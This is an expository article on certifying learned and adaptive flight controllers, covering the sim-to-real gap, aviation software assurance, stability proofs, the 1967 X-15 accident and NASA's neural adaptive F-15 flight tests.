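# Certifying learned controllers that move from simulation to the physical world

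## What a certificate for a learned controller would have to establish

A learned controller is a computer program that steers a machine, such as an aircraft, legged robot, satellite or car, and that gets its behaviour from training rather than from rules and equations written by an engineer. Most learned controllers are neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications and additions. A training procedure, usually run in a simulator, adjusts the constants in these chains, called weights, until the output is good. Certification is the step at which a regulator reviews the manufacturer's evidence and accepts that the machine is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation has detailed certification rules, but they were developed for hardware that wears out and software that people write line by line, so they are poorly suited to a network trained in a simulator.

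### Training in a simulator

A controller works in a feedback loop. It reads the sensors, computes a command, sends it to the motors or control surfaces, and reads the sensors again to measure the effect. A digital flight control system repeats this loop ten times a second or more. Each command changes the next reading, so errors can compound. A correction that arrives slightly late may push the aircraft further off target just as it was returning on its own, and the next correction will then be larger.

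Engineers call the rule that turns readings into commands a policy. Reinforcement learning finds one by trial and error: the policy acts, a scoring formula assigns a reward to each step (points for distance covered, say, and a penalty for a fall), and the training algorithm shifts the weights towards whatever earned more. Formally, the algorithm looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

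where $s_t$ is the state of the machine and its surroundings at step $t$, $a_t$ is the command, $R$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Early in training, a policy acts more or less at random, which could crash a real aircraft but does no damage in a simulator. Simulation is also cheap and fast. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes simulators that run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, faster than real time, and can repeat an experiment exactly, which no physical test rig can do. Policies trained in such simulators have controlled four-legged robots walking over rough ground and drones that beat human champions in races.

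No simulator is exact, though. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a system's behavior in the simulator and in the physical world, and it has several sources.

- Dynamics: most simulators treat a robot's limbs as perfectly rigid, while real limbs bend and vibrate under load.
- Sensors: a real depth camera loses readings on shiny or transparent surfaces, an effect that *Physical AI* (2026) lists among the ways simulated sensing goes wrong.
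- Delays: a simulated motor typically delivers its torque the instant the command arrives, and a real one lags.
- Wear: gears loosen with use, so the slack between their teeth (backlash) grows over the life of the machine.
- Weather: turbulence is chaotic, so even a perfect model of the air, started from a slightly wrong measurement, would soon predict the wrong gust.

Better software has not removed these problems. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) found that current simulation engines only partly capture actuator delay, backlash, friction and contact, and that many projects simplify contact further to save computing time. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a project on robotic grasping, found most of the same problems on its own hardware, including motors that saturate at high speed. As a result, the same command produced a different force, and so a different motion, on the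 real robot than in simulation.

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference between a particular policy's expected scores in the two, $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$. A policy that tolerates variation may lose little performance even if the simulator is inaccurate. Domain randomization relies on this by training across many simulators with varied masses, delays and friction. Conversely, a policy can lose a lot even when the simulator is fairly accurate, because training searches for high scores and can settle on a behaviour that scores well only because of a simulator error. Since training selects for the simulated score, a high score is weaker evidence of real performance than it seems. A small performance gap is also not enough for certification,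 because $J$ is an average, and the simulated and real averages can be close even when the rare disasters differ greatly.

### What certification means in aviation

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sorts failures by their worst effect, from minor (slightly more work for the crew) through major and hazardous to catastrophic (multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane). Failures with worse effects must be rarer. A catastrophic failure is allowed an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, and no single failure may have a catastrophic effect, however unlikely that failure is.

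The one-in-a-billion figure comes from the certification of Concorde. British regulators in the 1960s took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of these. That set a limit of one in ten million for all systems together. They then assumed that the systems could cause a catastrophe in at most a hundred ways and divided the limit equally among them, which gave one in a billion for each failure condition. The FAA states explicitly that this figure is not a target for the accident rate, and that meeting it on paper is not enough if experience shows that the failure can occur.

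Software needs different treatment because it does not wear out. A bug is present from the first day and causes a failure only when a particular input triggers it. Engineers could once find such errors in simple systems by testing everything. For systems with too many states to test this way, the FAA accepts "development assurance", a disciplined process for finding and correcting errors that is more rigorous where a malfunction would do more harm. Design assurance levels grade this rigour from A (failure would be catastrophic) to E (failure would not affect safety). Engineers use the level in place of a failure rate, which they do not compute for code.

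Certification requires both verification and validation. Verification shows that the system meets its written requirements. Validation shows that the requirements, and any models behind them, match the real task and the real world. In an example from *Physical AI*, a simulated test of inserting a part may record a success whenever the part reaches the right depth, even if the part would not hold in a real fixture. A controller can pass every such test, and so pass verification, even though the test is invalid.

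DO-178C governs airborne software. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) explains that each requirement must trace to the lines of code that implement it, the test cases that check those lines, and the test results. Code must also trace back to requirements, so that every line has a reason to be there. Developers then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercised. The strictest common measure, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests in which each condition in a decision changes the outcome. For example, if spoilers deploy when the aircraft is on the ground and the wheels are spinning, the tests must show that each of those two conditions affects whether the spoilers deploy. In ordinary code, a coverage gap indicates a missing requirement or behaviour that nobody specified,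 according to *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017).

DO-178C mostly leaves unstated why meeting its objectives should make software safe. Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the reasoning for the FAA in *Explicate ’78*. They found that at level D, the lowest level with any objectives, the argument is for correctness: the software's requirements properly refine those of the whole system, and the running code satisfies them. Safety also depends on a separate safety assessment, which is supposed to have put the right requirements in place for the system.

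### Why neural networks fit badly

A neural network has no intermediate requirements against which its code can be checked. An engineer can explain every constant in a conventional yaw controller by the physics or a requirement. A network's thousands or millions of weights come from training, and none can be traced to its own requirement. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes the links from requirement to design as broken and existing software guidance as inadequate for such systems.

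A requirement on the whole controller, such as keeping the aircraft's pitch within limits, makes sense for a neural network. Conventional methods can also check that the flight computer reproduces the trained network faithfully, which is useful because developers train networks on powerful machines and then move them to less powerful embedded ones. But there is no chain of requirements connecting the pitch limit to the network's weights.

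Structural coverage fails as well, because it doesn't show whether the controller does anything unintended. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) found that how the measure fails depends on the function applied at each neuron. With a smooth function such as tanh, the program contains no branches and full coverage is trivial. With ReLU, which passes positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, each neuron is a branch, so the number of possible combinations doubles with every neuron and full coverage becomes intractable.

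Durand and colleagues respond by treating the network as a black box. They would judge it by its measured probability of failure across the conditions of use, much as engineers qualify hardware. This approach requires someone to measure that probability, for which the design assurance level was a substitute.

### How much testing one in a billion takes

Suppose a controller fails with probability $p$ in each hour of operation, independently of every other hour. The chance that it runs for $n$ hours without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, or very nearly $e^{-pn}$. To rule out a given value of $p$ with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough failure-free hours to bring this chance down to 5%. Setting $e^{-pn} = 0.05$ gives $n \approx 3/p$, so ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion per hour takes about three billion hours without a failure.

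| Worst effect of failure | Assurance level | Allowed probability per flight hour (order of magnitude) | Failure-free hours needed | One machine, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | D | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months |
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

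These are best cases. A single failure raises the bound from about $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$. Retraining changes the weights, so the old version's hours are evidence about a different controller. The hours must also be a fair sample of the conditions of use, because a thousand hours of calm cruise provide almost no evidence about landing in a crosswind.

The argument is much older than learned controllers. Butler and Finelli made it at NASA about ordinary flight software, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission, and calculated that a tester would expect to wait over a million years for a single failure with one test unit, and 114 years with 10,000 units. They also examined a shortcut in which developers fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement.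 For one experimental program, the trend implied that developers would have to remove 23 bugs, the last of which alone would have taken about 340,000 years to show up. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest".

Ten thousand simulated aircraft running at a hundred times real speed would log three billion hours in about four months. Those hours would bound the failure rate in the simulator, but whether the bound applies to anything else depends on the sim-to-real gap.

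### The four claims

What remains is to build the case from parts. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. For a controller that learned in simulation, it needs four claims:

1. The controller is safe in the model.
2. The model matches the world closely enough.
3. Operation stays inside the operating domain, the declared set of conditions for which the evidence holds.
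4. Something limits the harm if any of the other claims turns out to be false.

Mathematics is most useful for establishing safety in the model, because the model is known and people can prove things about it or sample it billions of times. Only measurement can establish that the model matches the world closely enough. How close the match must be depends on the policy, since an error in the modelled tyre friction is harmless if the policy never relies on grip. The FAA remarks that any analysis is only as accurate as its assumptions, data and techniques, and Durand and colleagues want developers to validate any simulator through flight tests.

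To define an operating domain, Durand and colleagues ask for an exhaustive list of conditions, such as location, time of day and runway type, and how often each will occur. A controller's failure rate is an average weighted by those frequencies, so a controller with a low rate in daylight may have a high one on an airline's night routes. The list should also include the machine's condition, since worn gears can take a robot outside its domain even if it stays in the same building.

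Limiting the harm usually means adding an independent monitor and a trusted backup, an arrangement that aerospace engineers call run-time assurance. This can greatly reduce how reliable the network itself has to be. In the illustrative hazard analysis by Durand and colleagues, the function that supplies the aircraft's attitude may fail at most once in a billion approaches, while the neural network that detects the runway may fail once in ten thousand, because conventional subsystems bound and check its output. By the arithmetic above, 30,000 failure-free approaches would support the network's figure, and a test programme could fly that many.

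A rough inequality connects the claims. Let $p$ be the hourly probability of failure in the model, $\delta$ the most by which the real probability inside the domain can exceed it, $q$ the hourly probability of leaving the domain, and $r$ the probability that the safeguard misses once something has gone wrong. Then

$$P(\text{harm per hour}) \le (p + \delta + q)\, r$$

A perfect proof about the model sets $p$ to zero but does not change $\delta$ or $q$. Suppose 30,000 hours of real operation without a failure have bounded $p + \delta$ at one in ten thousand, and $q is about the same. Reaching one in a billion then requires a safeguard that misses no more than about one emergency in 200,000. That is a severe requirement, but the safeguard can be a small, conventional component whose requirements trace to code in the usual way.

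The weak point is $r$, because it is a conditional probability. It describes how the safeguard performs once the controller has already failed, and a faulty sensor that feeds both may make both fail at once. Butler and Finelli doubted that experiments could establish the independence of redundant software at these levels. Under the FAA's rules, failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent count as a single failure, and a single failure must never be catastrophic.

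### Frozen and adapting controllers

So far we have assumed that the policy is fixed. The FAA's roadmap calls such a system "learned". Training ends before deployment and the weights don't change afterward, so evidence about that version still applies to the system in flight. The developer may retrain on data from service, but each new version needs its own assurance before release.

An adaptive controller keeps changing its own parameters while it operates. It can adjust to a worn actuator or a damaged wing, and so close part of the sim-to-real gap by itself. But no one can qualify each version in advance, because the versions are created in flight. Durand and colleagues exclude such systems from their method because the aircraft would be running a model that nobody had verified. The FAA treats adaptive controllers as a research topic and warns that adaptation may make a controller worse.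 A certifier would have to examine the adjustment rule and establish that every setting it can reach, and every transition between settings, keeps the machine safe.

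## Stability proofs for adaptive flight control and the X-15 accident

Since the 1970s, control theorists have worked on proofs that an adaptive controller's adjustment rule keeps the aircraft stable, but designers wanted adaptive controllers long before the proofs existed. A control surface works by deflecting air, so its force is proportional to dynamic pressure (half the air's density times the square of the speed). On the X-15, a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968, dynamic pressure ranged from almost zero at high altitude to 1,889 pounds per square foot, according to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971). The controller's gain, the number by which it multiplies an error to get a command, has to be high when dynamic pressure is low and decrease as the pressure rises, because the same deflection then turns the aircraft more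 sharply.

Flight controllers usually handle changing flight conditions with gain scheduling. Engineers compute gains in advance for many conditions, and the controller looks them up from measured speed and altitude. Rushby writes in *Certification for Adaptive Controls* that there can be as many as 30 schedules, each of which needs certification. The controller must also blend between them. An adaptive controller instead measures how the aircraft responds and adjusts the gain accordingly, so it needs neither a table nor accurate aerodynamic data. In principle it can also cope with damage, but Rushby is sceptical because any certificate would have to state what damage it assumes, and a flight surface might come off cleanly or stay attached and flap.

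### The proof in one dimension

Let $x$ be an error, such as the difference between the actual and desired pitch rate, and let it obey

$$\dot{x} = ax + u$$

where $u$ is the command and $a$ is a constant that the designer does not know. If $a$ is positive, the error grows when nobody corrects it. The controller applies $u = -kx$, which gives $\dot{x} = (a-k)x$, so the error dies away if the gain $k$ is larger than $a$. Since the designer doesn't know how large that is, the adaptive rule raises the gain for as long as there is any error:

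$$\dot{k} = g x^2$$

The positive constant $g$ sets the speed of adaptation.

To show that this works, theorists use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like stored energy: if it can never increase, the system cannot run away. Here it is

$$V = \frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{(k-k^*)^2}{2g}$$

where $k^*$ is any fixed number greater than $a$. The controller never uses $k^*$, which appears only in the proof. Differentiating gives

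$$\dot{V} = x\dot{x} + \frac{(k-k^*)\dot{k}}{g} = (a-k)x^2 + (k-k^*)x^2 = (a-k^*)x^2$$

The terms in $k$ cancel. Because $k^*$ exceeds $a$, $V$ falls whenever $x$ is not zero, so both the error and the gain stay bounded. $V$ cannot fall by more than its starting value, so the integral of $x^2$ over all time is finite. Since $x$ also changes at a bounded rate, $x$ must tend to zero. The result holds for every value of $a$ and every starting point.

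The proof does not establish what the final gain will be. In this system $(k-a)^2 + gx^2$ stays constant, so the final gain is $a + \sqrt{(k_0-a)^2 + g x_0^2}$, where $k_0$ and $x_0$ are the starting values. With $a = 1$, $g = 1$ and $k_0 = 0$, an initial error of 1 leads to a final gain of 2.4 and an initial error of 16 leads to 17, although any gain above 1 would stabilize the system. The proof also gives no safety margin. Nguyen (2018) notes in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* that standard Lyapunov theory cannot predict how close a system is to instability, a measure that flight control engineers require for conventional designs.

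### Adding noise and slow actuators

Suppose a steady gust adds a constant push $d$ to the equation. For a given gain, the error settles near $d/(k-a)$, which is small but never zero. The rule for $k$ contains a squared term and nothing that could lower the gain, so the gain keeps rising, roughly as $(k-a)^3 = 3gd^2t$. Random noise has the same effect because it also keeps $x$ away from zero.

Engineers call this parameter drift. It is hard to detect from outside the controller because the error shrinks and the command settles at $-d$, while only the internal gain grows without limit. This growth is harmless in the one-line model.

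Now put two actuator lags of 0.1 seconds each between the command and the aircraft, with $a = 1$. For a fixed gain, the motions of the loop are then the roots $s$ of

$$(s-1)(0.1s+1)^2 + k = 0.01s^3 + 0.19s^2 + 0.8s + (k-1) = 0$$

The Routh–Hurwitz test, a standard check that every root decays, requires $k > 1$ and $0.19 \times 0.8 > 0.01(k-1)$, so the loop is stable only for gains between 1 and 16.2. Above 16.2, the corrections arrive too late, and the aircraft oscillates about 1.4 times a second with growing amplitude. The growing error then raises the gain even faster.

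With $d = 1$ and $g = 1$, the drift takes about 20 minutes to reach 16.2. With a push a tenth as strong, it takes more than 32 hours, so the controller would work well and keep improving throughout a one-hour test flight.

The proof's algebra is correct, but the cancellation in $\dot{V}$ requires the command to act immediately, and lags delay it. Actuator lag and structural bending are examples of unmodelled dynamics, which are real behaviour that the designer's equations leave out. Adding a single lag of 0.1 seconds to the model would not have exposed the problem, because the loop would still be stable at every fixed gain above 1.

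### Rohrs's counterexamples

By the end of the 1970s, several groups had proved stability for much more general adaptive controllers. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) examined the assumptions behind these proofs in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. All the proofs required the designer to know the plant's relative degree, roughly the number of lags between a command and its effect. In the example above, it is one in the model and three once the actuators are included. The proofs used this knowledge to guarantee that a key part of the loop never shifted a signal's phase by more than 90 degrees, a quarter of a cycle, at any frequency. Models of physical systems predict phase very inaccurately at high frequencies, so nobody can guarantee this for real hardware.

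Rohrs and colleagues then identified how the instability starts. The adjustment rule multiplies the error by a measured signal and adds up the product over time. If the error and the signal both contain a sine wave of the same frequency, with amplitudes $A$ and $c$ and a phase difference $\phi$, the product averages $\tfrac{1}{2}Ac\cos\phi$, and the parameter climbs steadily for as long as the wave lasts. The output of this part of the loop can therefore become arbitrarily large relative to its input, which they call infinite gain.

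The wave can come from a pilot's command, if the command contains a frequency at which the real aircraft does not match the model. It can also come from a disturbance of any frequency, including a constant offset or the 60-hertz hum of mains electricity. As the parameter climbs, it raises the gain of the loop until the loop excites the dynamics that the model left out. Simulations confirmed the reasoning, though parts of it were heuristic.

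In 1983 the group concluded that engineers could not use these algorithms in practice, because the physical system would eventually become unstable. The journal version by Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), under the same title, concludes only that instability is likely if engineers implement the algorithms directly as published. Between the two versions, other researchers had argued that a sufficiently varied command would let the controller identify the plant properly and so tolerate some modelling error. Rohrs and colleagues replied that the tolerable error might be extremely small, and that the variation must be mostly at low frequencies, because high-frequency inputs were one cause of the instability. The paper had caused enough argument that the journal printed a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström after it.

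Others reached similar conclusions using different methods. In *Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control*, Ioannou and Kokotovic (1984) distinguished five kinds of instability, including parameter drift and instability from adapting too fast. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) pointed out that even very small time constants in the hardware can make the phase condition fail.

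### The repairs and what they cost

Most repairs stop the gain from drifting. The example shows how each works, with $a = 1$, $g = 1$, a push of $d = 1$ and the two actuator lags.

A dead zone switches adaptation off while the error is small. If the threshold is 0.1, the gain stops at 11, safely below 16.2. But the controller then leaves errors of up to 0.1 uncorrected, and the designer must know in advance how strong disturbances can be, because a disturbance of 2 would carry the gain towards 21.

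Leakage makes the gain decay towards zero unless errors sustain it: $\dot{k} = gx^2 - \sigma k$. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the gain settles at about 5.3. In calm conditions, however, it falls to $k = a$, which is just enough to hold the aircraft, and a steady error of $\sqrt{\sigma a/g} = 0.1$ remains. The original rule would remove that error completely.

Projection puts a hard limit on the gain. A cap of 10 works well while the aircraft stays the same. If damage raises $a$ to 4, the loop with the same actuators is stable only for gains between 4 and 7.2, so the cap permits gains above 7.2 that destabilize it. The designer therefore needs to know the range of possible aircraft beforehand, but adaptation was supposed to make that knowledge less important. Nguyen also warns that stability can fail under bounding methods in general if the dynamics change substantially.

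L1 adaptive control, which Hovakimyan presents as a way to separate adaptation from robustness, estimates the disturbance quickly but passes the correction through a low-pass filter before it reaches the actuators. The filter removes commands too rapid for the hardware to follow, but it also adds delay and leaves disturbances above its cutoff frequency uncorrected. The designer has to choose a cutoff low enough to protect the actuators and high enough to keep the aircraft under control, so this method too requires some knowledge of both.

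### How the MH-96 set its gains

The third X-15 carried an adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96, while pilots selected the gains on the other two. The MH-96 predated the stability theory and had no stability proof. Its designers relied instead on the observation that the highest gain an aircraft will tolerate is the one at which the control loop begins to oscillate.

For pitch and roll, a simple model converted the pilot's stick movement into a desired rate of rotation, with a time constant of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. The controller multiplied the difference between the desired and measured rates by a variable gain and sent the result to the tail surfaces. A circuit called the gain changer isolated the signal at the frequency where the loop would start to oscillate and compared its strength with a fixed reference. It raised the gain when the signal was below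 the reference and lowered it when the signal was above, so the system, by design, normally operated close to instability.

The designers had studied the MH-96 on analogue computers and flown a prototype on an F-101 fighter. When they connected the system to a ground simulator containing the X-15's own linkages and actuators, they found much more slack than in the F-101. The slack absorbed small oscillations, so the gain drifted above its stable value unnoticed until a larger movement took up the slack and shook the controls. Then the X-15's horizontal tail resonated on a flight with the older, lower-gain system, so the MH-96 needed a deep filter at the resonant frequency. The filter's delay caused new oscillations, and the engineers had to lower the whole range of gains.

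The finished system flew 65 times with only two persistent failures. Pilots preferred it to the fixed-gain system outside the atmosphere and during re-entry, and rated the two about equally elsewhere. The gain was usually somewhat off its ideal value, but pilots seldom noticed.

Thompson and Welsh's *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* describes two ways the gain changer could set the wrong gain. If turbulence, electrical noise or the pilot's movements contained the frequency it was measuring, it would lower the gain needlessly. If large, slow signals saturated the electronics and hid a real oscillation, it would raise the gain too far. The tail surfaces would then swing at their maximum speed in a limit cycle, an oscillation that sustains itself at constant amplitude. Saturation made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll on two flights, because the same surfaces controlled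 pitch and roll.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams's X-15 dropped from a B-52 at 45,000 feet at 10:30:07 to climb to about 250,000 feet with several experiments aboard. One experiment used a probe in the right wingtip pod, and the probe had never flown so high on the X-15. Its commercial motor contained a high-voltage component that began to arc a minute after launch, in thin air at about 90,000 feet. The electrical noise lasted nearly three minutes.

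The noise made the gain changer lower the gains. In dense air this would hardly have mattered, since the aircraft handled acceptably even at minimum gain. At high altitude, however, the X-15 steered with small rockets, known as reaction controls. The MH-96 switched these on when its average gain rose past 90 percent of maximum and off when it fell below 60 percent, because high gain normally meant thin air. With the gain held down, the automatic reaction controls were off for most of the arc above the atmosphere, and the cockpit gave no indication of this. The automatic controls happened to come back on just before each of Adams's scheduled manoeuvres, so the aircraft responded when he tested it.

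Engineers had seen this fault during development, when sharp stick movements lowered the gain enough to switch off the reaction controls. They had filtered out the pilot's inputs and changed the switching logic to tolerate brief dips in gain, but electrical noise then caused the same fault.

Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstructed the rest second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. Adams reported computer and instrument warning lights at 10:31:28. Six seconds later he switched his main attitude instrument to a precision mode for an experiment. He rocked the wings further than planned, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right. Near the top of the climb, at about 266,000 feet, he took manual control of the reaction controls with a separate stick. From then on, his inputs fitted the instrument's normal mode rather than the precision mode he had selected, and they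 turned the aircraft further off its heading. At 10:33:01 the flight controller had told him his heading was going in the right direction.

By about 240,000 feet, the X-15 was flying sideways, and it entered a spin at nearly five times the speed of sound. Adams radioed "I'm in a spin" at 10:34:01. During the spin, his large control inputs and the fast rotation masked the signals that normally lowered the gains, and all three gains reached maximum. The rotation rate also exceeded the threshold of a circuit meant to detect a failed gyroscope, and the circuit disconnected the yaw damper.

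The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the tail surfaces went into a limit cycle as the air thickened rapidly and the pitch gain remained far too high. They swung through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees per second, completing a cycle every 1.5 seconds, so they could not also damp pitch or roll. After 17 seconds of this oscillation, the loads broke the aircraft apart, and Adams was killed.

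### Why the accounts differ

Accounts of the accident disagree about how much the adaptive system contributed. Rushby attributes the crash and the pilot's death to adaptive control, and the caption to Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight*, citing a NASA report, attributes the accident to a "stable, albeit non-robust" adaptive controller. Barshi and colleagues also look at earlier causes. They fault managers for not requiring tests of the probe in flight conditions, and the aircraft's design and ground control for not alerting Adams to the malfunctions. They think the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had called it off at the first clear signs of trouble. A NASA (2015) article on the same investigation emphasizes that the attitude instrument did not show which mode it was in.

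The pilot's role is also disputed. The accident board speculated that Adams was prone to disorientation and, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, recommended screening future X-15 pilots for vertigo. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected his flying during the boost or the experiments. But they think he forgot to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to the manual stick, and that disengaging it would probably have prevented the limit cycle.

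NASA's accounts agree fairly well on the mechanism, and in them the adaptive gain was wrong twice, in opposite directions. It was too low on the way up, which removed the automatic controls that would have resisted the turn off heading, and too high on the way down, which destroyed the aircraft. A controller with no gain changer would have avoided both errors, though not the arcing motor or the misread instrument. Thompson and Welsh's 1970 verdict still seems about right. They did not think the adaptive concept was solely responsible, but wrote that it "cannot be absolved", because it was supposed to work despite such practical complications. The system had functioned as designed, but the design did not account for this combination of events.

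### A provable controller for the same aircraft

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky asked what a controller based on modern stability theory would have done. They simulated the X-15 with the MH-96 and modelled the electrical fault as an 80 percent loss of effectiveness in one tail surface, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off heading, left its planned path near the peak and began to roll rapidly, and the gains oscillated. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. They then replaced the MH-96 with a scheduled conventional controller plus an adaptive part whose stability they could prove, and the simulated aircraft completed the manoeuvre.

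They concluded that with such a controller all of the program's roughly 200 flights would have been safe. The simulation doesn't support a claim that strong. It modeled a weakened tail surface, but in NASA's account, noise lowered the gains and switched off the reaction controls. The simulation also replaced the pilot with an automatic loop, so it couldn't reproduce a pilot misreading an instrument.

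Their proof includes a limit on how far a control surface can move, which the older theory left out. They set this limit at 30 degrees. When the X-15 broke up, its tail was oscillating within a range of 20 degrees, but the tail had reached the limit on how fast it could move. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) later gave a proof that covers both limits, with simulations of three aircraft models.

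More simulation might not have revealed the X-15's limit cycle in advance. NASA's investigators explained it with describing functions, a pencil-and-paper method from the early twentieth century. The method replaces a nonlinear part, such as an actuator at its speed limit, with a gain and delay that depend on the size of the oscillation, so engineers can predict when an oscillation will sustain itself. Jeb Orr, one of the investigators, thought designers who relied only on simulation might have missed this case.

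Years after testing neural networks in flight, NASA chose a simpler adaptive design for its Space Launch System rocket. The rocket relies mainly on a fixed-gain controller. The adaptive part raises the gain when the rocket strays too far from its commanded attitude and lowers it when unwanted frequencies appear. In 2013, an F/A-18 fighter programmed to respond like the rocket flew more than 100 test trajectories with this controller. Orr and VanZwieten argue that engineers have to design such a controller around the whole vehicle, including its bending, sloshing propellant and actuators.

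The one-dimensional proof remains correct for a plant with no noise and no lag. Later theorems cover plants with bounded disturbances, slower actuators or limited control surfaces because theorists added those features to the equations after something had gone wrong without them. A proof about a trained network likewise holds for an aircraft only if the equations include everything that matters in that aircraft, which in the X-15 included the motor of a wingtip experiment.

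## Flight tests of neural adaptive controllers and the obstacles to certifying them

*Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* (Burken and Larson, 2009) reports that research on adaptive control declined after the X-15 crash. One reason to return to it was that it might help control damaged aircraft. Belcastro, in *Validation and Verification of Future Integrated Safety-Critical Systems Operating under Off-Nominal Conditions*, cites an analysis of 126 loss-of-control accidents between 1979 and 2009, which killed 6,087 people. Engineers design autopilots mainly for normal conditions, and many autopilots disengage when something breaks, leaving the pilot with an aircraft that no longer responds as expected. Gain scheduling is little help because nobody can compute gains in advance for every way a wing or tail can fail. A controller that learns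 in flight might not need precomputed gains.

NASA tested this idea on a heavily modified F-15 fighter in a project called the Intelligent Flight Control System.

### How the F-15 controller learned

In the project's first design, described by Tech Briefs, a neural network estimated the aircraft's stability and control characteristics, and a conventional algorithm used these estimates to compute the gains. In the second design, which flew in 2006, the network corrected the commands directly. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) explains how it worked. A reference model calculated how a well-behaved aircraft would respond to the pilot's stick. A conventional controller then solved simplified equations of motion backwards to find the control surface movements needed for this response. When the real aircraft's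 response differed from the reference model's, the network added a correction.

There were three networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw. Each was just a weighted sum of its inputs, and together they had 23 weights. Eighty times a second, the computer adjusted each weight $w$ by the rule

$$\dot{w} = -G\,(e\,b + L\,|e|\,w)$$

where $e$ is the error, $b$ is the input that the weight multiplies, $G$ sets the speed of learning and $L$ is a damping constant. The first term is the kind of rule that Rohrs and colleagues had shown to be vulnerable. The second term is a form of leakage. Because it is scaled by the error, the weight stops decaying in calm flight, so the controller does not forget what it has learned.

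The designers also put hard limits on the weights and used dead zones. They set each dead zone's threshold at 120 percent of the errors they saw when flying moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator with no failures.

### Limiting what the network could do

The F-15's flight control system had four redundant channels, but the neural network ran on a single research computer. Burken and Larson's team therefore assumed that the network's output could jump to an extreme value at any time. They tried to prove the system stable with Lyapunov methods, but the attempt was inconclusive, so they verified the protection around the network instead.

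The team required that even the worst jump jolt the aircraft by no more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways, and that no manoeuvre exceed 80 percent of the structural load limit. Two monitors on the redundant flight computers enforced the limits. One estimated the loads at 40 places on the airframe and disengaged the network if any was too high. The other, called a floating limiter, kept a window around the network's recent commands. Inside the window, a command could change at any rate. When a command reached the edge, the window moved only at a fixed slow rate, the network received a signal to stop learning, and a counter started. If the command stayed at the edge too long, or reached an outer limit, the flight computers disengaged the network and faded back to the conventional controller over one second.

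The limiter thus allowed large corrections that built up slowly but treated sudden ones as faults, although a sudden failure of the aircraft might require such a correction. It disengaged the network 14 times during the project, but that count does not show how many disengagements were necessary.

### A frozen tail surface

The F-15 gets most of its pitch and roll control from two horizontal tail surfaces, or stabilators. To imitate a jam, the engineers used software to freeze the left one at its normal trimmed position or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. A fore-and-aft stick movement then produced half the expected pitching moment, and the aircraft rolled faster than it pitched.

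Two test pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper–Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control). Ratings of 1 to 3 are satisfactory, and a rating of 7 means the aircraft is controllable but performs inadequately. Without a failure, both pilots gave ratings of 2 or 3. The team hoped to show that adaptation after a failure would improve the handling by one full level, about three points.

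The failure turned out to be too mild for that. Pilot A at first gave it a 6 for moving into position and a 5 for holding position, but on a later date rated the same failure 3 for both. The pilots had unconsciously learned to move the stick diagonally, which cancelled much of the unwanted roll. This practice effect was larger than any improvement from switching the network on.

Adaptation had mixed results. In one flight with the surface frozen 2 degrees from trim, Pilot A found the aircraft less sluggish and much closer to normal. This matched the measurements, in which the peak of the pitch response moved from 2.1 to nearly 3 radians per second and the unwanted roll near that frequency fell by about 30 percent. But Pilot B rated the sideways handling 7 in two of three flights because the aircraft had developed a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's late corrections feed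 the motion they are meant to stop. Without adaptation, Pilot B had rated the same two failures 4 and 3 for holding position.

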